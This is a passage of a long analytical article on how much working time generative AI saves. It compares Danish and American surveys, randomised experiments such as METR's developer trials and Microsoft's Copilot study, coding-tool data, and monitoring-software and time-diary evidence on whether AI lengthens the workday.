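Users whose employers encourage chatbots also report saving more time. If encouragement only brought in doubtful users, the average saving should fall, because the people who expected the most from chatbots had already started. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore argue that encouragement must also make the tools more useful to those who have them. By contrast, fewer users report saving any time when employers offer training alone. The researchers suspect that such courses are often about preventing misuse, and they found that trained workers more often had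 new tasks involving ethics and compliance.

Employers did not choose their policies at random, so those with the most to gain from chatbots may have been more likely to encourage them. The pattern held after adjusting for the firm's age, size and productivity, and for the tasks people did within their occupation. Still, workers whose managers keep recommending a tool may feel that they ought to be saving time with it, and answer accordingly.

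### Where the time goes

Most users say they spend the time they save on other work. In the 2025 version, 80% said they moved it to other tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. In the 2026 version, 85% of users who reported saving some time said they used it for other tasks, 29% for more of the same task, 7% for more breaks and 6% for more leisure. People could pick several answers.

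These answers fit the flat recorded hours, but workers were answering a hypothetical question about what they expect to do if chatbots save time on a task. They were describing a plan or a habit, and few of them can have tracked how they used a particular half-hour. Some may also have hesitated to tell a national statistics office that they would take longer breaks.

### New tasks, for users and others

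Chatbots also increased the workload of 17% of users, mostly by creating new kinds of task, according to the 2025 version. About 8% of users have new tasks where employers have taken no initiative, compared with roughly 17% where employers are active.

The researchers asked people to describe these tasks in their own words, and two coders sorted the answers. In the 2026 version, about two fifths of the AI-related tasks involve producing something with a chatbot, such as drafts, ideas or summaries of data. About a third involve checking the output for errors or making sure its use follows legal and ethical rules. About a quarter involve fitting the tools into existing workflows. Software developers, for instance, give coding assistants feedback and examples from their own projects, and legal staff write their organisation's rules on AI use.

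Some of this work falls on people who don't use chatbots. About 4% of non-users reported new workloads, as did 10% of teachers who had never used a chatbot for work. Their pupils use chatbots, so the teachers have to detect and deal with AI-written homework. Other teachers mentioned rewriting exams and assignments.

The 2.8% doesn't include a measure of the time these tasks take, because nobody asked workers about it. It's unclear whether a user who said she saved 30 minutes had already subtracted the time she spent checking the result. Non-users with new tasks had no savings to subtract the time from. Teachers who use chatbots save 0.7% of their time on average, or about 16 minutes a week, and checking a few suspicious essays could easily take longer than that. But some of the new tasks are things that people now have time for, and users who report larger savings are also more likely to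 report new tasks.

### Surveys in other countries

In November 2024, American workers who had used generative AI in the previous week said that it had saved them 5.4% of their hours, almost twice the Danish figure (Bick, Blandin and Deming, *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*, 2025). That is a little over two hours in a 40-hour week. The savings were very unequal. According to ITIF's *Frequent generative AI users report saving hours weekly at work* (2025), a summary by an American think tank, 20.5% of these users saved four hours or more, as did 33.5% of those who used the technology every day.

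Bick, Blandin and Deming have repeated the survey every quarter. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* reports the hours saved as a share of the hours worked by all employed adults, including those who don't use AI. According to The FRED Blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, that share rose from 1.6% to 2.2% between late 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of workers who used generative AI for work in a given week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%.

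If users work about as many hours as everyone else, dividing the first pair of figures by the second gives a saving of between 5% and 6% per user at both dates. So the growth came almost entirely from more people using AI, and the average user seems to have saved no more in 2026 than in 2024, although the tools had improved a great deal. Early users may have saved more by 2026, while newcomers with less to gain pulled the average down. The growth was also uneven across jobs. Bick and colleagues estimate that the share of all hours saved in business and financial occupations rose from 1.5% in early 2025 to 3.2% a year later.

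In March 2026 the US Census Bureau similarly asked people who had used AI at work in the previous week how many more hours they would have needed to finish their work without it. A quarter said less than one hour and 31% said one to two, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026). Route Fifty's *AI is already on the job, and Census is keeping count* (2026) reports the remaining answers: 15% said three to four hours, another 15% said more than four, 10% said AI had saved them no time, and 3% said it had slowed them down. Taking the middle of each range, and six hours for the top one, gives an average of about two hours, or 5% of a 40-hour week, which is close to the result of Bick and colleagues.

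This reading assumes the answers cover a whole week's work, which seems the natural way to understand the question. However, the Bureau's own headline refers to completing "tasks" faster, and CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* describes the hours as time saved on a single task. If that were right, a person with several such tasks could save a day or more each week, and the Census figures would differ greatly from those of the other national survey.

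The largest figure comes from the Work AI Institute, which surveyed 6,000 "digital workers" in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia in the winter of 2025–26. They said AI saved them about 11 hours a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI is cutting hours of office work*. They also spent more than six hours a week "botsitting", the institute's word for checking the output, correcting mistakes and rerunning prompts. If the 11 hours don't already allow for this, the net saving is under five hours.

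The AI company Glean, which sponsors the institute, has an interest in findings of large savings. The finding about botsitting may also suit Glean, though it looks less convenient for a seller of AI. Paul Leonardi, a co-author of the study, attributes part of the wasted time to gathering the right files and documents for the AI, and Glean sells a tool for searching a company's internal information.

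### Why the answers differ so much

| Survey | Whose time | What people reported | Share of working time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard, late 2024 | anyone in 11 Danish occupations who had ever used a chatbot for work | minutes saved on a day of use | 2.8% |
| Bick and colleagues, November 2024 | US workers who used generative AI last week | extra hours needed without it | 5.4% |
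| Bick and colleagues, spring 2026 | all US workers aged 18–64 | extra hours needed without it | 2.2% |
| U.S. Census Bureau, March 2026 | US workers who used AI last week | extra hours needed without it | about 5% |
| Work AI Institute, winter 2025–26 | "digital workers" who use AI | hours saved per week | over 25% |

Much of the gap between the Danish and American estimates of time savings, 2.8% and 5.4%, comes from who counts as a user. The Danish average includes people who tried a chatbot four times in a year and saved almost no time. The American average covers only people who used AI in the week before the survey, who are mostly regular users.

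The Danish figure can be converted to a saving for weekly users. Adopters made up 64% of workers in the 11 occupations and saved 2.8% of their time, which is 1.8% of all the workers' time. About 35% of the workers used a chatbot at least weekly, and nearly all of the saving must be theirs, since even a person who saves 90 minutes once a month saves less than 1% of her time. Dividing 1.8% by 35% gives a saving of about 5% for weekly users. This is close to the American result, but partly by luck, because the Danish survey covers only occupations where chatbots are useful and the American one covers all occupations.

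No such conversion will turn 5% into the 11 hours saved in the Work AI Institute's survey, whose respondents use AI far more. Botsitting took up 37% of their time with AI, so if it came to six hours a week, they used AI for over 16 hours, compared with 49 minutes for Danish adopters. They reported saving about 40 minutes per hour of use, less than the Danes' 76, though the comparison is rough because the two surveys probably meant slightly different things by using a tool. People who spend two fifths of their week with AI are unlikely to be typical of office workers.

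The answer options also affect the results. Humlum and Vestergaard counted every saving of more than an hour a day as 90 minutes, so the most they could record for any Danish worker was 7.5 hours in a 40-hour week. None of the 25,000 workers could have reached the Work AI Institute's average, however much time chatbots saved them.

The questions also require different kinds of estimates. Someone asked how many minutes she saved on a typical day of use has to remember several such days and average them. If she is asked how many more hours last week's work would have taken without AI, she has to imagine doing the whole week without it. She may include jobs she would never have started without the tool, which would inflate her answer even though she didn't finish anything sooner.

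### How far to trust the answers

All of these figures depend on workers' estimates of how long a task would have taken without AI. Experiments that timed people show that they sometimes misjudge their own speed. Humlum and Vestergaard accept that users may overstate their savings, in which case 2.8% is an upper limit. They add that workers' answers about pay agreed well with official records, so respondents don't seem to exaggerate in general. That is only mildly reassuring, because workers see their pay every month but have to estimate the time they save.

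Comparisons between groups that answered the same question are more reliable than the amounts they reported. If everyone had claimed twice the time they really saved, the true average would be 1.4% rather than 2.8%, but marketing staff would still save about ten times as much as teachers. The comparison is misleading if some groups exaggerate more than others, which is a particular worry for workplaces where managers promote the tools.

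Measuring time saved also misses some of the benefits users report. In the 2026 version, 53% of adopters said that chatbots had improved the quality of their work, and 48% said that chatbots had made it more creative. If a lawyer writes a better contract in the same time as before, the improvement adds nothing to the 2.8%.

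## What experiments find, and why the gains are larger

Experiments with AI tools usually find gains of 15% or more, and in one well-known experiment people finished a writing task in 40% less time. Danish users estimated that they saved 2.8% of their working hours. These findings can both be right, because the experiments measured people doing work that suited the tool, whereas the Danish figure covers all of users' working time, including days when they don't use a chatbot.

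### What random assignment adds

In a randomised experiment, researchers decide by lot who uses a chatbot, whereas in the Danish study workers and their employers decided. Keen or able workers are then no more likely than others to get the tool, so if there are enough participants, any clear difference between the groups can be attributed to it. The researchers can also time both groups instead of relying on guesses about how long a task would have taken without AI.

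Random assignment does not make the tasks typical, however. If researchers test a chatbot only on writing letters, even a perfect experiment measures only its effect on writing letters.

### The experiments that set expectations

For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks from their own occupations and gave a randomly chosen half access to ChatGPT. The people with ChatGPT took 40% less time than the others, and independent evaluators rated their work 18% higher, according to MIT's *Study finds ChatGPT boosts worker productivity for some writing tasks*. They typically spent about 3 minutes before pasting in a large block of text and another 14 minutes editing it, finishing about 10 minutes faster than the others.

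Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer support agents at a company that sells business software. The company introduced an assistant that followed each chat and suggested replies, which agents could edit or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour. Less skilled agents gained 30%, while the best gained a little speed and lost a little quality. New agents also learned faster. After two months with the tool, they did as well as agents without it who had more than six months' experience.

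Economists often cite this study alongside the experiments, but the company did not assign the AI assistant at random. It gave the assistant to different agents at different times, and the researchers compared agents who had it with those who did not yet. The result depends on much the same assumption as the Danish pay comparison, that without the assistant both groups' outcomes would have changed in the same way.

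Programmers showed the largest gain. Sida Peng and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers to write a basic web server, a program that sends pages to browsers. Those with GitHub Copilot, which then mainly suggested code as people typed, took 55.8% less time, according to the review *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026). Zheyuan Cui and colleagues (2024) tested the same tool in three field experiments with developers in their ordinary jobs and found a 26% productivity gain.

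Some of these percentages measure increases in output, and others measure reductions in time. Resolving 15% more issues per hour means spending about 13% less time on each issue, while taking 55.8% less time means more than doubling output per hour. The tools also differed, since only Noy and Zhang tested a chatbot of the kind in the Danish survey. The others tested assistants that made suggestions without being asked, inside programs that people already had open.

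### Microsoft Copilot in 66 firms

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms, run between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of the workers, chosen at random, got Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside Outlook, Word and the meeting program Teams. It can summarise a chain of e-mails, draft text or answer questions about a meeting. Nobody had to use it. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells Copilot and supplied the activity logs.

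| Activity | Hours a week before | Change for everyone offered Copilot | Change for regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| E-mail outside working hours | 2.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Stretches of 30 minutes or more without e-mail | 26.2 | +1.4 | +4.0 |
| Teams meetings | 5.2 | no significant change | no significant change |
| Writing and editing in Word | 1.6 | no significant change | no significant change |

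Workers with Copilot replied to as many e-mail conversations as before and completed about as many documents. Regular users finished documents they wrote with colleagues about 25% sooner, in nine days instead of twelve, but showed no such gain on documents they wrote alone.

The last column covers people who used Copilot in at least half the weeks of the trial. They chose to use it that much, so comparing them directly with everyone else would bring back self-selection. Dillon and colleagues instead took the effect on everyone offered Copilot and divided it by the extra share of regular users that the offer created. The two e-mail figures, 1.3 and 3.6 hours, imply that this share was about 36%. This method attributes the whole effect to regular users, so 3.6 hours is too high if occasional users also saved time.

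The e-mail figures also depend on how the researchers defined time spent on e-mail. They counted an e-mail session as continuing until 15 minutes passed without the person opening another message. Someone who glances at a message every ten minutes while writing a report is therefore counted as being on e-mail all morning. If Copilot leads her to deal with her messages all at once, her e-mail time falls sharply even if she reads no faster. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report on over 6,000 workers at 56 firms, reports a much smaller saving of half an hour per week in time spent reading e-mail.

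Meeting time did not fall, although people used Copilot more in Teams than in any other program. Dillon and colleagues suggest that workers can change how they handle their own inbox but need their colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting. The median worker had only one close colleague with Copilot. The results were similar for workers with more such colleagues, but even in that group only 37% of close colleagues had it on average, so this comparison is a weak test of what happens when a whole team has it.

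### Programmers who thought they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared developers' actual speed with the speed they believed they had reached. Sixteen developers each worked on a software project to which they had contributed for an average of five years. The projects averaged over a million lines of code.

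Becker and colleagues wanted to avoid two weaknesses of earlier programming studies. A basic web server is a standard exercise that AI models have probably seen many times in training. In field experiments, researchers often count the pieces of code that people submit, and this count can rise just because a developer splits the same work into smaller pieces. So the researchers had the developers list 246 real tasks in advance and decided by a simulated coin toss whether AI was allowed on each one. Every developer worked both with and without AI, which made a comparison possible with so few people. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

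The measure was the average time with AI allowed, divided by the average time without it, minus one:

S = (time with AI ÷ time without AI) − 1

A negative S means AI saved time. The result was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. The estimates compare as follows for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning specialists' forecast | 62 minutes |
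| Developers' forecast | 76 minutes |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 119 minutes |

The developers' forecasts for individual tasks tracked the actual times fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.6. They could tell a long task from a short one but misjudged the difference AI made. People who answer a survey about time saved have to estimate that same difference.

Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to the code. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well, probably because an expert gains less from suggestions and has more unwritten knowledge that the AI lacks.

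The trial shows that experienced people can believe they are saving time when they are losing it, but the exact size of the slowdown, 19%, is uncertain. Tasks with AI took 34% longer in the raw data, but they were also slightly harder, and the researchers corrected for that. The developers logged their own working times, although recordings provided a check. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to beginners, new projects or unfamiliar code. One also cannot subtract the 39-point gap between belief and measurement from the Danish answers, because an office clerk who asks for a first draft is in a very different position from these developers.

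#### The follow-up

METR (2026) started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero. The estimate for the original group had gone from a 19% slowdown to an 18% speed-up, although one review, *Vibe Coding* (2026), describes it as essentially unchanged.

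The true saving was probably larger, because many developers were no longer willing to work without AI. Some declined to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said he or she avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The trial therefore missed some of the work on which AI saves the most time. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once or did something else while an agent worked, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

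### Why 15% turns into 3%

Humlum and Vestergaard attribute the gap between the experiments and their survey mainly to how often people use chatbots, which tasks they have and what their employers do. Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much each reason contributes. The table starts from 15%, the low end of the experimental gains.

| Step | Share of all working time saved |
|---|---|
| 15% saved on every working day | 15% |
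| A chatbot used on only 3 days in 10 | 4.5% |
| 6.5% saved on those days instead of 15% | 2.0% |
| Frequent users save more each time | 2.8% |

Infrequent use is the biggest reason the Danish savings are smaller than those in experiments. The typical Danish user used a chatbot every third or fourth day, which alone reduces the saving to less than a third. Users also saved less on the days they used one, which reduces the remaining saving by more than half. The larger savings of frequent users offset part of these reductions.

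Humlum and Vestergaard estimate that workers save 6–7% of their time on days they use chatbots, and the table uses the middle of that range. Even this may be slightly high, since their average saving of 25 minutes would be closer to 5% of an eight-hour day.

#### Suitable tasks

A chatbot can be just as useful in an office as in an experiment and still save only 6.5% of the day, or 31 minutes out of eight hours. If it cuts writing time by 40%, as in Noy and Zhang's experiment, a worker needs only about 78 minutes of suitable writing to save that much. The rest of her day may consist of meetings, phone calls and work that a chatbot can't help with. The choice of tasks could therefore explain why people save less time on days they use a chatbot than the experiments suggest, but the survey did not measure how much suitable work they had, so we don't know whether it explains the whole difference.

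Support agents are unusual because they spend most of the day answering customers' chats. Their assistant could help with nearly everything they did, so a 15% gain on chats was close to a 15% gain for the whole job. A teacher might spend 40% less time on a letter to parents but save little time over a week, because such letters are a small part of the job.

Researchers have also concentrated on the occupations where Danish workers report the largest savings, such as marketing, software development and customer support. Marketing staff whose employers encouraged chatbots saved 6.8% of their working time, which closes about a third of the gap between 2.8% and 15%. They used a chatbot on roughly half of their working days, so weighting each worker by how often they used one gives a saving of about 13% on those days. The support agents' time per issue fell by the same percentage. The two kinds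 of evidence thus nearly agree for people who have suitable work and use the tool, though the marketing figure still depends on the workers' own estimates.

#### Workplaces

In an experiment, researchers provide the tool and a task to use it on. When Alibaba tested an AI agent in customer service in August 2024, it gave the agent only the chats it had classed as suitable, and staff dealt with the rest, according to *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026). In an ordinary office, workers have to find out for themselves where AI helps. Even among the firms that volunteered for the Copilot trial, average use ranged from 6% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another. A worker's firm predicted their use better than their industry or earlier work habits did.

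In the Danish data, this reason alone explains little of the gap. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots saved 3.6% of their time, compared with 2.8% for all users. Even if encouragement caused the whole difference, extending it to everyone would close less than a tenth of the gap. But encouragement may mean only an e-mail from management, so this estimate probably understates what a well-run introduction could achieve. In workplaces that combined encouragement with training and a company chatbot, 19% of workers reported saving more than an hour a day, according to the 2026 version by Humlum and Vestergaard.

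These contributions overlap, so they can't simply be added up. Marketing staff save more partly because they use chatbots more often, for instance.

Two further differences make the gap harder to explain. If users overstated their savings, the true Danish figure is below 2.8%. The Danish average also covers only people who chose to use chatbots, and they probably benefit more than those who did not. Experimenters usually average over everyone who got the tool, including people who would never have tried it on their own.

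The Copilot trial is a useful check on the Danish figure because it assigned access to the tool at random, and participants did their normal jobs and could ignore it. Those offered Copilot spent 1.3 fewer hours per week on e-mail, about 3% of a 40-hour week. The close match with the Danish figure is partly luck, since the trial tested a different tool and its e-mail measure may exaggerate the saving, but both studies found savings of a few per cent.

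### Tools and savings since 2024

Programmers probably save more time now than they did at the last Danish survey in late 2024, but how much more is uncertain. There is much less evidence of an increase for other office workers, although the tools have changed a lot.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives a sense of the change. It uses real freelance projects to test AI agents, which are programs that carry out work in many steps on their own. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at launch, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

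The time an agent saves also depends on how long people spend checking its work, so that score does not mean that AI saves freelancers 41.3% of their time. Suppose an office has ten projects that would each take staff 10 hours, and gives them all to an agent that gets four right. The staff don't know in advance which four, so they have to check all ten. If checking takes one hour per project, they avoid 40 hours of work and spend 10 hours checking, which saves 30 hours out of 100. If checking takes four hours per project, they save nothing. Time spent explaining the projects to the agent would reduce the saving, while partly usable results would increase it. The score also doesn't measure how many people have such projects to hand over, or how many of them use agents.

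In METR's first trial, developers who could use AI models took longer over their tasks. Yet one of those models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 62.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of fixing faults in real software, when it ran inside an agent program.

#### More code than finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), the largest study of newer coding tools, followed more than 100,000 developers through three generations of tools. Developers with automatic code suggestions recorded about 40% more commits, which are saved sets of changes to a program. Adding agents that work alongside the developer raised the total gain to 140%, and adding agents that work alone raised it to 180%. The number of released software versions rose by only 30%.

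The researchers matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, rather than assigning tools at random. The estimates will be too high if developers tend to adopt a tool just as they start a big project, although the two groups' trends did not differ before adoption. The drop from 180% to 30% is harder to explain this way, because both figures are for the same developers.

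Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to the work that people still do themselves, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. They describe each stage of production with a formula in which code and human work need each other. With equal weights, which are an assumption made here for simplicity, it is:

Y = (½·C⁻³ + ½·H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Y is output, C is the amount of code and H is human work, and all three start at 1. The exponent −3 follows from the researchers' estimate that code and human work are poor substitutes for each other (an elasticity of substitution of 0.25). If AI doubles C while H stays the same, Y rises by 21%. Even with unlimited code, Y rises by only 26%, because people have no more time to review it.

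Data from the software company Faros AI show a similar pattern. *Vibe Coding* reports that by May 2026 the company's panel of 22,000 developers still showed individual gains, but review time and bugs per developer had grown several times faster. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) cites a McKinsey study from August 2026, which found that 25% of organisations had at least doubled their productivity with AI, while 30% had become less productive.

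#### What programmers now believe

Programmers' own estimates have risen much faster than the measured gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the wording. On one version of that question, they estimated 2 times for March 2026 and, in retrospect, 1.3 times for March 2025.

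People answer the two questions differently because AI changes which tasks they take on. A researcher may use it to spend an hour building an interactive chart that would otherwise have taken three days. She built the chart many times faster, but she would not have made it without AI, so she has not gained three days for her other work. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR e-mailed responded, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

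Records of actual use have a similar problem. METR (2026) examined how seven of its technical staff used a coding agent in January 2026 and estimated that the assisted tasks would have taken between 1.5 and 13 times as long without it. The researcher who made the estimate thinks the true productivity gain is much lower, partly because people choose to give agents the tasks that agents do well. Epoch AI, a research group, examined the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It estimated that on a small but growing share of working days, a contributor produced work that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. AI models estimated those hours, and the contributors work for or around a company that builds such tools.

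In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR, which had reviewed the company's internal data, called the polls very weak evidence and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The two figures measure different things, but they show that a large gain on individual tasks may be a poor guide to a whole company's progress.

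#### Other office work

Outside programming, the American survey by Bick and colleagues suggests that the average user saved 5% to 6% of working time in both late 2024 and spring 2026. Recent trials have produced mixed results. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to edit the design of a social media app with or without AI tools. Product managers saved time on the simpler edits, while professional designers saved time only on the most complex edit and showed no significant saving overall.

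*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment at Alibaba in which an assistant for customer service staff shortened chats and improved customer ratings. But customers were just as likely to come back within three days, and the tool disrupted the work of the best agents. A shorter chat saves the company less time if the customer has to return.

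## What happens to the length of the working day

Humlum and Vestergaard found no change in recorded hours, but the Danish registers count only paid hours. An accountant's recorded hours stay the same if she starts answering e-mail at ten at night, or if she finishes early on full pay. Computer logs, workplace observation and time diaries can pick up some of these changes. Most of this evidence suggests that people who use AI work longer days, but little of it can show that AI is the reason.

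### What recorded hours leave out

Statistics Denmark defines a paid hour as one that an employer pays wages for or that a salary covers. The figures come from employers' monthly payroll reports. Paid hours follow working time fairly closely for people on an hourly wage, but for salaried staff they are in effect the hours in the contract, including those that fall during holidays, plus any paid overtime.

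The Danish result means that adopters' contracted hours and paid overtime did not change much. The 2% limit is about 45 minutes in a 37-hour week. Unpaid evening work could have grown by far more than that without affecting the estimate.

The result for hourly wages has the same gap, because the recorded wage is earnings divided by paid hours. Someone who earns 40,000 kroner a month on a 37-hour contract gets about 250 kroner per paid hour. If she starts working 40 hours a week for the same salary, her pay per hour worked falls 7.5%, to about 231 kroner, but her recorded wage stays at about 250.

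Denmark also has a series for "hours performed", but Statistics Denmark calculates it from paid hours, multiplying them by the usual ratio of performed to paid hours and adjusting for the season. Only the national accounts add unpaid overtime. They also leave out paid holiday, so they come closest to the time people spend at work. But they are totals for the economy, so they can't be used to compare chatbot users with colleagues who don't use chatbots.

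### Longer days in computer logs

The most widely reported figure comes from ActivTrak, an American company that sells software for monitoring employees' computer activity. Its study, *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users* (2026), covers the activity of 9,140 office workers at 467 companies between 1 April and 25 September 2026. The average day lasted between 8.42 and 9.08 hours in the groups that used AI, and 7.58 hours among non-users, according to Infobae's *Los empleados que usan IA trabajan hasta 90 minutos más por día* (2026). The difference is 50 to 90 minutes, depending on the group.

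According to InfoCom's *ActivTrak* (2026), ActivTrak sorted users by how long they spent in AI tools each day. Light users spent less than 10 minutes, regular users 10 to 45 minutes, and heavy users more than 45 minutes in at least five separate sessions. If the range of 8.42 to 9.08 hours covers all three groups, as it seems to, even light users had days at least 50 minutes longer than non-users. Less than 10 minutes with a chatbot seems unlikely to add 50 minutes to a day, so light users probably had longer days for some other reason, which could also account for much of the gap among heavy users.

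One possible explanation for AI users' longer working days is the kind of job they have. Suppose that 100 people have jobs with nine-hour days, 100 have jobs with seven-hour days, and AI has no effect on the hours of either group. If 80 people in the first group and 40 in the second use AI, users work an average of 8 hours 20 minutes a day and non-users 7 hours 30 minutes, a 50-minute gap that comes entirely from the difference in jobs.

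Long days also make it easier to count as a heavy user. Someone at her computer for ten hours has more chances to open an AI tool five times than someone who works part-time or spends the afternoon with clients. And people with too much to do may turn to AI because they are already working late.

#### What counts as a workday

In its annual report, ActivTrak (2026) defines a workday as the time between the first and last activity on an employee's computer. This measure can overstate working time, which is nearly the opposite of the problem with paid hours. If someone works from nine to five and then answers one message at nine in the evening, her workday goes from 8 hours to 12, including lunch, the school run and dinner. In 2025 the average workday in ActivTrak's data was 8 hours 44 minutes, of which employees spent 6 hours 36 minutes in programs and websites that the company classed as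 productive.

Heavy users spent 18 more minutes a day than non-users on productive work outside their scheduled hours. This work made up 32.3% of heavy users' working time and 31.9% of non-users', so the extra minutes came from heavy users' longer day rather than a greater tendency to work late. Both shares are high, so some of the schedules in the software probably don't match the hours people have agreed to work.

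The logs also show that heavy users' work was more fragmented. They worked for an average of 37.8 minutes without interruption, against 48.2 for light users. They switched programs slightly more often than non-users, 1.09 times an hour against 0.95. People whose AI was built into a program they already used switched 0.6 times an hour, while those who used it in a browser switched between 1.7 and 4.2 times. Heavy users spent less of their time in formal meetings, 3% against 5%. These comparisons have the same weakness as the one for the length of the day, since software engineers tend to have built-in tools and operations managers tend to use the browser.

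#### ActivTrak's interest and its wording

ActivTrak wrote that the results "may suggest" that employees use the time AI frees to take on more work. Gabriela Mauch, who heads its research division, went further in a comment in TechRadar's *The goal can’t simply be AI usage*. She said the research shows AI "contributes to longer workdays", but a comparison of users with non-users cannot show that AI lengthens the workday.

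ActivTrak benefits if managers worry about what AI is doing to their staff. In April 2026 it announced an add-on called AI Insights, which measures how employees use AI and how their work changes. Mauch advises employers to judge AI by measurable gains, which ActivTrak sells tools to measure. The company's data are still worth using because few others have them, but its commercial interest is a reason to look at how its figures fit together.

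### ActivTrak's earlier figures

They do not fit together well. The gap between users and non-users changes a great deal from one ActivTrak report to the next.

| ActivTrak report | Comparison | Difference per day |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | workday of AI users and non-users | +8 minutes |
| July 2026 | productive time of AI users and non-users | +17 minutes |
| July 2026 | workday of people with AI built into their workflow and people who use it for single tasks | −19 minutes |
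| October 2026 | workday of AI users and non-users | +50 to +90 minutes |

The July figures cover 120,620 workers, about thirteen times as many as the October ones. ActivTrak's *Only 2% of Workforce Has Reached the Stage Where AI Transforms Workflows* (2026) presented the shorter days of its most advanced users as a possible sign of efficiency. Three months later, the company reported longer days. ActivTrak warns against comparing figures across its reports because its definitions change, so the table cannot show that the gap is growing. It does make the 90-minute figure seem less stable among people who use AI.

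The annual report has a before-and-after comparison, which should be better evidence. ActivTrak followed 10,584 people at 376 companies for 180 days before and 180 days after they started using AI. Time spent did not fall in any category of work, and it rose by 104% in e-mail, 145% in chat and messaging, and 94% in business management tools.

Increases that large are hard to believe as changes in an ordinary day. ActivTrak says the increases ranged from 27% to 346% across all categories. If every kind of work took at least 27% more time, someone with six and a half productive hours a day would have gained at least an hour and three quarters. Yet in the July report, AI users were only 17 minutes ahead of non-users. ActivTrak also lists a 5% increase in collaboration, which it defines to include chat and messaging, and 5% is below that range.

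One possible explanation is that many people in the comparison were new to their firms. An employee who joined in May and first used AI in July would have two months of activity in the "before" and six in the "after" period. A comparison group of people who did not start using AI would help test this, but ActivTrak reports none.

In the same data, the trend for the whole workforce is less dramatic. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of employees using AI tools rose from 53% to 80%, while the average workday became nine minutes shorter and productive time grew by 19 minutes. Many other things changed in those years, so the shorter day is also weak evidence about AI, but it counts somewhat against the idea that AI adds an hour or more to the workday of everyone who starts using it.

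### Eight months inside a technology company

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of Berkeley's Haas School of Business studied how AI might lengthen the working day at an American technology company with about 200 employees. From April to December 2025, they observed the office two days a week and conducted about forty interviews with staff in engineering, product, design and operations, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*.

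Counts reports for the University of California that employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and spread their work over more hours of the day, often without being asked. AI made people feel able to do things they would previously have left alone. An article by the two researchers in *Harvard Business Review*, which Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, describes employees working on several tasks at once. Some wrote code by hand while AI produced another version. Others ran several agents in parallel, or returned to tasks they had long put off, because AI could work on them in the background. Willison, who writes about programming with language models, recognised the pattern and called the productivity boost exhausting.

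This helps explain how a tool can save time on every task without shortening the day. If a designer finishes a screen in two hours instead of three, then spends the saved hour trying to fix some code herself, her day is no shorter. If she also sends an agent one more request after dinner, the time between her first and last work activity grows, though she may have worked only a few more minutes.

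Observation was a good way to find this mechanism but not to measure how common it is. The study had no similar company without AI for comparison, and people at growing technology firms may have many other reasons to take on more work. The reported findings also didn't include a count of hours, and people who spread their work over more of the day may take longer breaks, so their total hours may not rise. The staff also used agents, whereas the Danish survey asked about chatbots in 2024.

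### Time diaries

Time diaries record work whether or not it is paid, and they separate working time from the gaps around it. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses the American Time Use Survey, in which interviewers take people through the previous day in 15-minute steps. The data cover 124,385 people aged 16 to 65, surveyed between 2004 and 2023. The study counts work done at home but not commuting, and it excludes the technology sector to focus on people who use AI rather than build it.

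The diaries contain no question about AI, so the researchers relied on exposure, a rating of how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up. They first compared 2022 with 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT came out. In simplified notation, the equation is:

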